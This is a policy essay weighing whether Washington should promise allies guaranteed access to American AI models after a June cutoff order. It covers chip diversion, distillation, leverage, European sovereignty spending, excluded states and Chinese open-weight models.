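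Anthropic itself accepts that governments need some power of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein that he wanted outside assessors to judge the risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Urgency can justify acting fast, but it is a weaker reason to leave allies out. The order followed about a day of tense calls between Anthropic and officials including Lutnick, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director. That was enough time to call the British and Japanese governments. Urgency also doesn't explain why the government published no evidence in the 18 days after the order. An emergency clause would have let it act the same evening and give its reasons later.

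### Leaks through allied countries

Each country with assured access is another place where a rival could get the technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) mentions allegations that Malaysia and Singapore have served as grey markets for chips bound for China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee, the day before the June order, that computing power would probably decide the AI contest with China. He said Chinese chips were falling further behind, largely because of American and allied controls. If he is right, each diverted chip becomes more valuable to a Chinese laboratory as the gap grows.

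A rival with accounts on a hosted model can distil it without stealing the weights. American companies do not officially serve Chinese users, but many Chinese researchers reach American models through proxies abroad, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An account registered in an allied country would help to hide distillation, and a promise that delayed closing such accounts would make it easier.

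It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. One US official told Reuters in November that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A limited promise could still let a company close a suspicious account at once. It would only stop the government from cutting off a whole country because of that account. The best-known diversion cases also involve companies in Southeast Asia, so they are weak evidence about what a hospital in Lyon or a ministry in Tokyo would leak.

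The United States also needs allies to help stop leaks. Chatham House recommends restricting chips, controlling the queries people can send to models, and checking who uses the models through the cloud. It argues that these controls work only if countries apply them together, because smugglers exploit the gaps between national rules. If the American government refuses to promise anything, it keeps its freedom to act but may get less of this help.

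### Pressure on allies to keep their side

An ally that already has its guarantee has less reason to enforce unpopular controls. Its companies lose sales to China, while much of the benefit goes to the United States. Washington would also struggle to prove that the ally was enforcing the controls poorly, since an export office that inspects too few shipments may not be breaking any rule.

France's behaviour gives American officials some reason to worry that Europeans want access without the obligations. France had opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica. Reiners reports that it dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's chipmaking machines.

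Chavez's condition that allies keep their security commitments would need audits behind it, or an ally could keep its protection with half-hearted enforcement.

The current system does not reward cooperation much either. A government deciding next year whether to tighten its controls on China could reasonably ask what the Dutch and Japanese gained in June from their own controls.

### Access as leverage

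A promise would also weaken the threat of a cutoff, which some in Washington see as a useful bargaining tool.

The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the US government can now "leverage its market dominance" to serve its economic and security interests. President Trump was less specific, telling Axios that "the problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe "has to be very careful".

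American diplomats tell allies that they have nothing to fear. In a cable of 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them to push back against talk of a kill switch, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. "There is no government 'magic button,'" he wrote, arguing that "pausing narrow uses" of a powerful technology did not amount to one. But the June order covered every use of two models by every foreigner. Kessler told Congress the same week that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He was warning developers, but allied governments depend on the same models.

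In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg tells countries to build on their own strengths and trade with trusted partners instead of copying American technology. He points out that the United States had no national champion in 5G equipment, so it bought from allies and built software and cloud services on top. He does not mention the risk of a cutoff, which is greater with AI because a supplier can shut off a hosted model within hours, whereas a 5G base station keeps working after delivery.

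Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. He argues that the June order was a hasty reaction to a security scare, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off the services of the country's most profitable companies. He recommends that Washington make the promise, which would give up little leverage if he is right.

Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the order. But he told Reuters that allies were hard to reassure because the administration had used tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries.

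Leverage may also shrink if a supplier uses it. The Chicago Policy Review argues that American leverage will last only while the capability gap is large and allies find the terms of dependence credible. The administration has accepted similar reasoning about China. According to Reiners, it relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips in 2025 because it feared that Huawei would take the market if China couldn't buy them.

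### Have allies changed what they buy?

Chavez argues that allies will build up their own digital infrastructure whether or not Washington limits its powers, and that each visible cutoff gives them another reason to do it without American technology. Six months after the June order, allies' purchases provide only modest evidence of this.

Much of the European policy that commentators link to the order predates it. The European Commission presented its sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*. Fortune reported that the proposal would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

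The EU joined Pax Silica within two weeks of the order. EU finance ministers pressed for guaranteed access to Anthropic's systems, and Austria suggested hosting the company in Europe, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). These were attempts to get closer to an American supplier, but the EU has also explored a partnership with Canada that could strengthen their bargaining position and help them look for alternatives to American AI.

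Public money is a better test of the EU's commitment than speeches. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the EU had spoken of €20 billion for them in February 2025. So the public commitment shrank, even though the cutoff came only seven weeks before the tender.

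Some corporate examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters at a Paris conference in June that they were already using American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). That same week, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* that France's domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir's data tools with ChapsVision's, but nothing public ties that decision to the order.

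Surveys and industry data from after June suggest that most companies did not switch suppliers. In July the ifo Institute, a German economic research body, surveyed 5,600 German firms. Kiara (2026) reports that 88% used American cloud services, software or AI, and 32% thought their dependence was very risky. Among firms aware of the risks, 42% planned to do nothing about them. In September *KI aus China?* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that American AI providers were extending their lead among German companies and that hardly any companies used Chinese AI.

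Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* gives a likely reason: most European companies choose AI for its performance and price. It also says worried companies might not adopt new technology at all. American suppliers would then lose sales that never show up as a switch to a competitor.

There are signs of smaller changes:

- Foreign banks are under pressure to add more AI providers because of the June restrictions, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*.
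- Microsoft agreed in July to offer Mistral's models to customers in a form that runs fully disconnected from the cloud, Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reports.
- Airbus extended its partnership with Mistral to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026), though the original agreement dates from May.

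These companies are adding a second supplier or a fallback, and few are leaving American AI. Large technology contracts last for years, and the June order was short and did little practical damage. Their staying therefore doesn't prove that allies have nowhere else to go, though Washington could take it that way. A longer cutoff of systems that hospitals relied on would test Chavez's prediction much better.

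### A promise that an ally might not want

An ally could decline the offer because a place on a list of trusted partners is still a favour, and joining might mainly give the supplier one more thing to take away. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned nine days before the June order that aligning with a superpower "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis". This proved true for the UAE in June, despite its own deal with Washington.

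Omran Sharaf, the UAE official who wants partners to help set the standards, seems to want more than a place on a list of trusted partners. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, he described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". A partner that had helped write the tests for dangerous models would at least know what might trigger a cutoff. But the United States would have to share some of its classified methods, and partners might push for weaker tests.

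**Laws at home.** The European Commission says its legislation is not up for negotiation. One reason to refuse is that conditions on AI access can spread to unrelated subjects. In his July cable, Rubio told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, including network fees for American companies and requirements that they follow local content moderation rules. These measures have little to do with keeping chips out of China, but a country whose hospitals need American permission to keep their AI running would find it harder to refuse American demands about such measures.

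The chip security plans in the 2025 trade deal show that the Commission's position leaves more room for a deal than it seems to. The EU could accept rules on guarding data centres and screening customers, and ask for a clause barring the supplier from adding conditions on other subjects.

Washington also has a complaint, because under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act it could be guaranteeing supply to a market that was closing to American companies. But Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told Raconteur that foreign companies could still nearly always sell to the public sector if they showed that their services protected European interests.

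An ally might decline because the offer could limit its work with China and with other partners. Brookings warns that the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" could also cover a joint project between Japan and Europe, for example, that did not involve China. An ally would then give up its chance to build an alternative in exchange for a promise it did not fully trust. Even the narrower demand, to avoid Chinese technology, has been harder for allies to accept since June. MacCarthy argues that countries will not give up Chinese models if they might lose access to American ones overnight.

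**Building at home.** A promise could also make an ally complacent. If Washington guaranteed the supply, finance ministers would find it easier to cut spending on domestic AI, and in ten years the country might have no engineers or companies to fall back on. Brookings argues that middle powers need enough capacity and choice of their own to stop "dependence becoming subordination". It suggests they concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

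The drop in European gigafactory funding suggests that governments can underspend even without a guarantee, and the GPS pledge did not stop Europe from building Galileo. Domestic projects also often need American supplies. Japan's Noetra, which 44 companies and organisations have backed to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A promise that covered chips would make that project safer.

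### States left off the list

A list of protected allies excludes most of the world, as the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule did. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a world in which a country's ability to train its own frontier models may depend on White House approval. A Chinese university has reason to stress this dependence, but governments in Africa or Latin America could easily worry about it too.

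Unlisted states could end up worse off in practice, even though they have no promise to lose now. If computing power is scarce, suppliers may serve the protected countries first. Washington might also cut off an unlisted country more readily, since that would break no promise.

Cybersecurity gives the protected countries a reason to care about those left out. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and damaged more than 200,000 systems around the world, according to Chatham House. Attacks like this spread through networks with unpatched software. If only allied defenders can use the best models to find flaws, weak networks elsewhere remain a danger to everyone connected to them. Allies could reduce this risk by sending fixes and warnings to every country, without sharing the models.

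The United States would also risk losing these countries to China. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department staffer, warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries come to rely on cheap Chinese AI and infrastructure that does not work with American systems. A supplier could limit the problem by publishing what a country must do to join the list, as Congress did for arms exports under AUKUS.

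### Chinese models as an alternative

An American guarantee is worth less if an ally can download a good Chinese model for free and run it on its own machines. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the best American models. Reiners, however, calls them comparable in performance and much cheaper to run. Saif Khan, the former Biden official, expects much of the world to prefer them "at least on the margin" after the June order.

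MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models already account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. OpenRouter's customers tend to compare models, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary companies. Bitkom's finding that German companies hardly use Chinese AI is probably a better guide to Europe.

Orange compares running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because the model sends no data abroad. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch the model off. But it is harder to inspect than a painting and might contain hidden flaws or biases, and the best chips to run it on are American.

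China may also stop releasing its best models for anyone to download. MacCarthy wrote in July that Beijing was moving towards requiring the most capable Chinese models to be closed and available only to approved users, partly because it feared the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Allies would then have only the copies they had already downloaded.

A free model that is a few months old is good enough for routine office work, so a guarantee covering only such work would be worth little to an ally with its own chips. A few months' lag matters far more in cyber defence, so allies would gain most from guaranteed access to the newest models for that work. American officials also have the strongest security reasons to refuse that guarantee.
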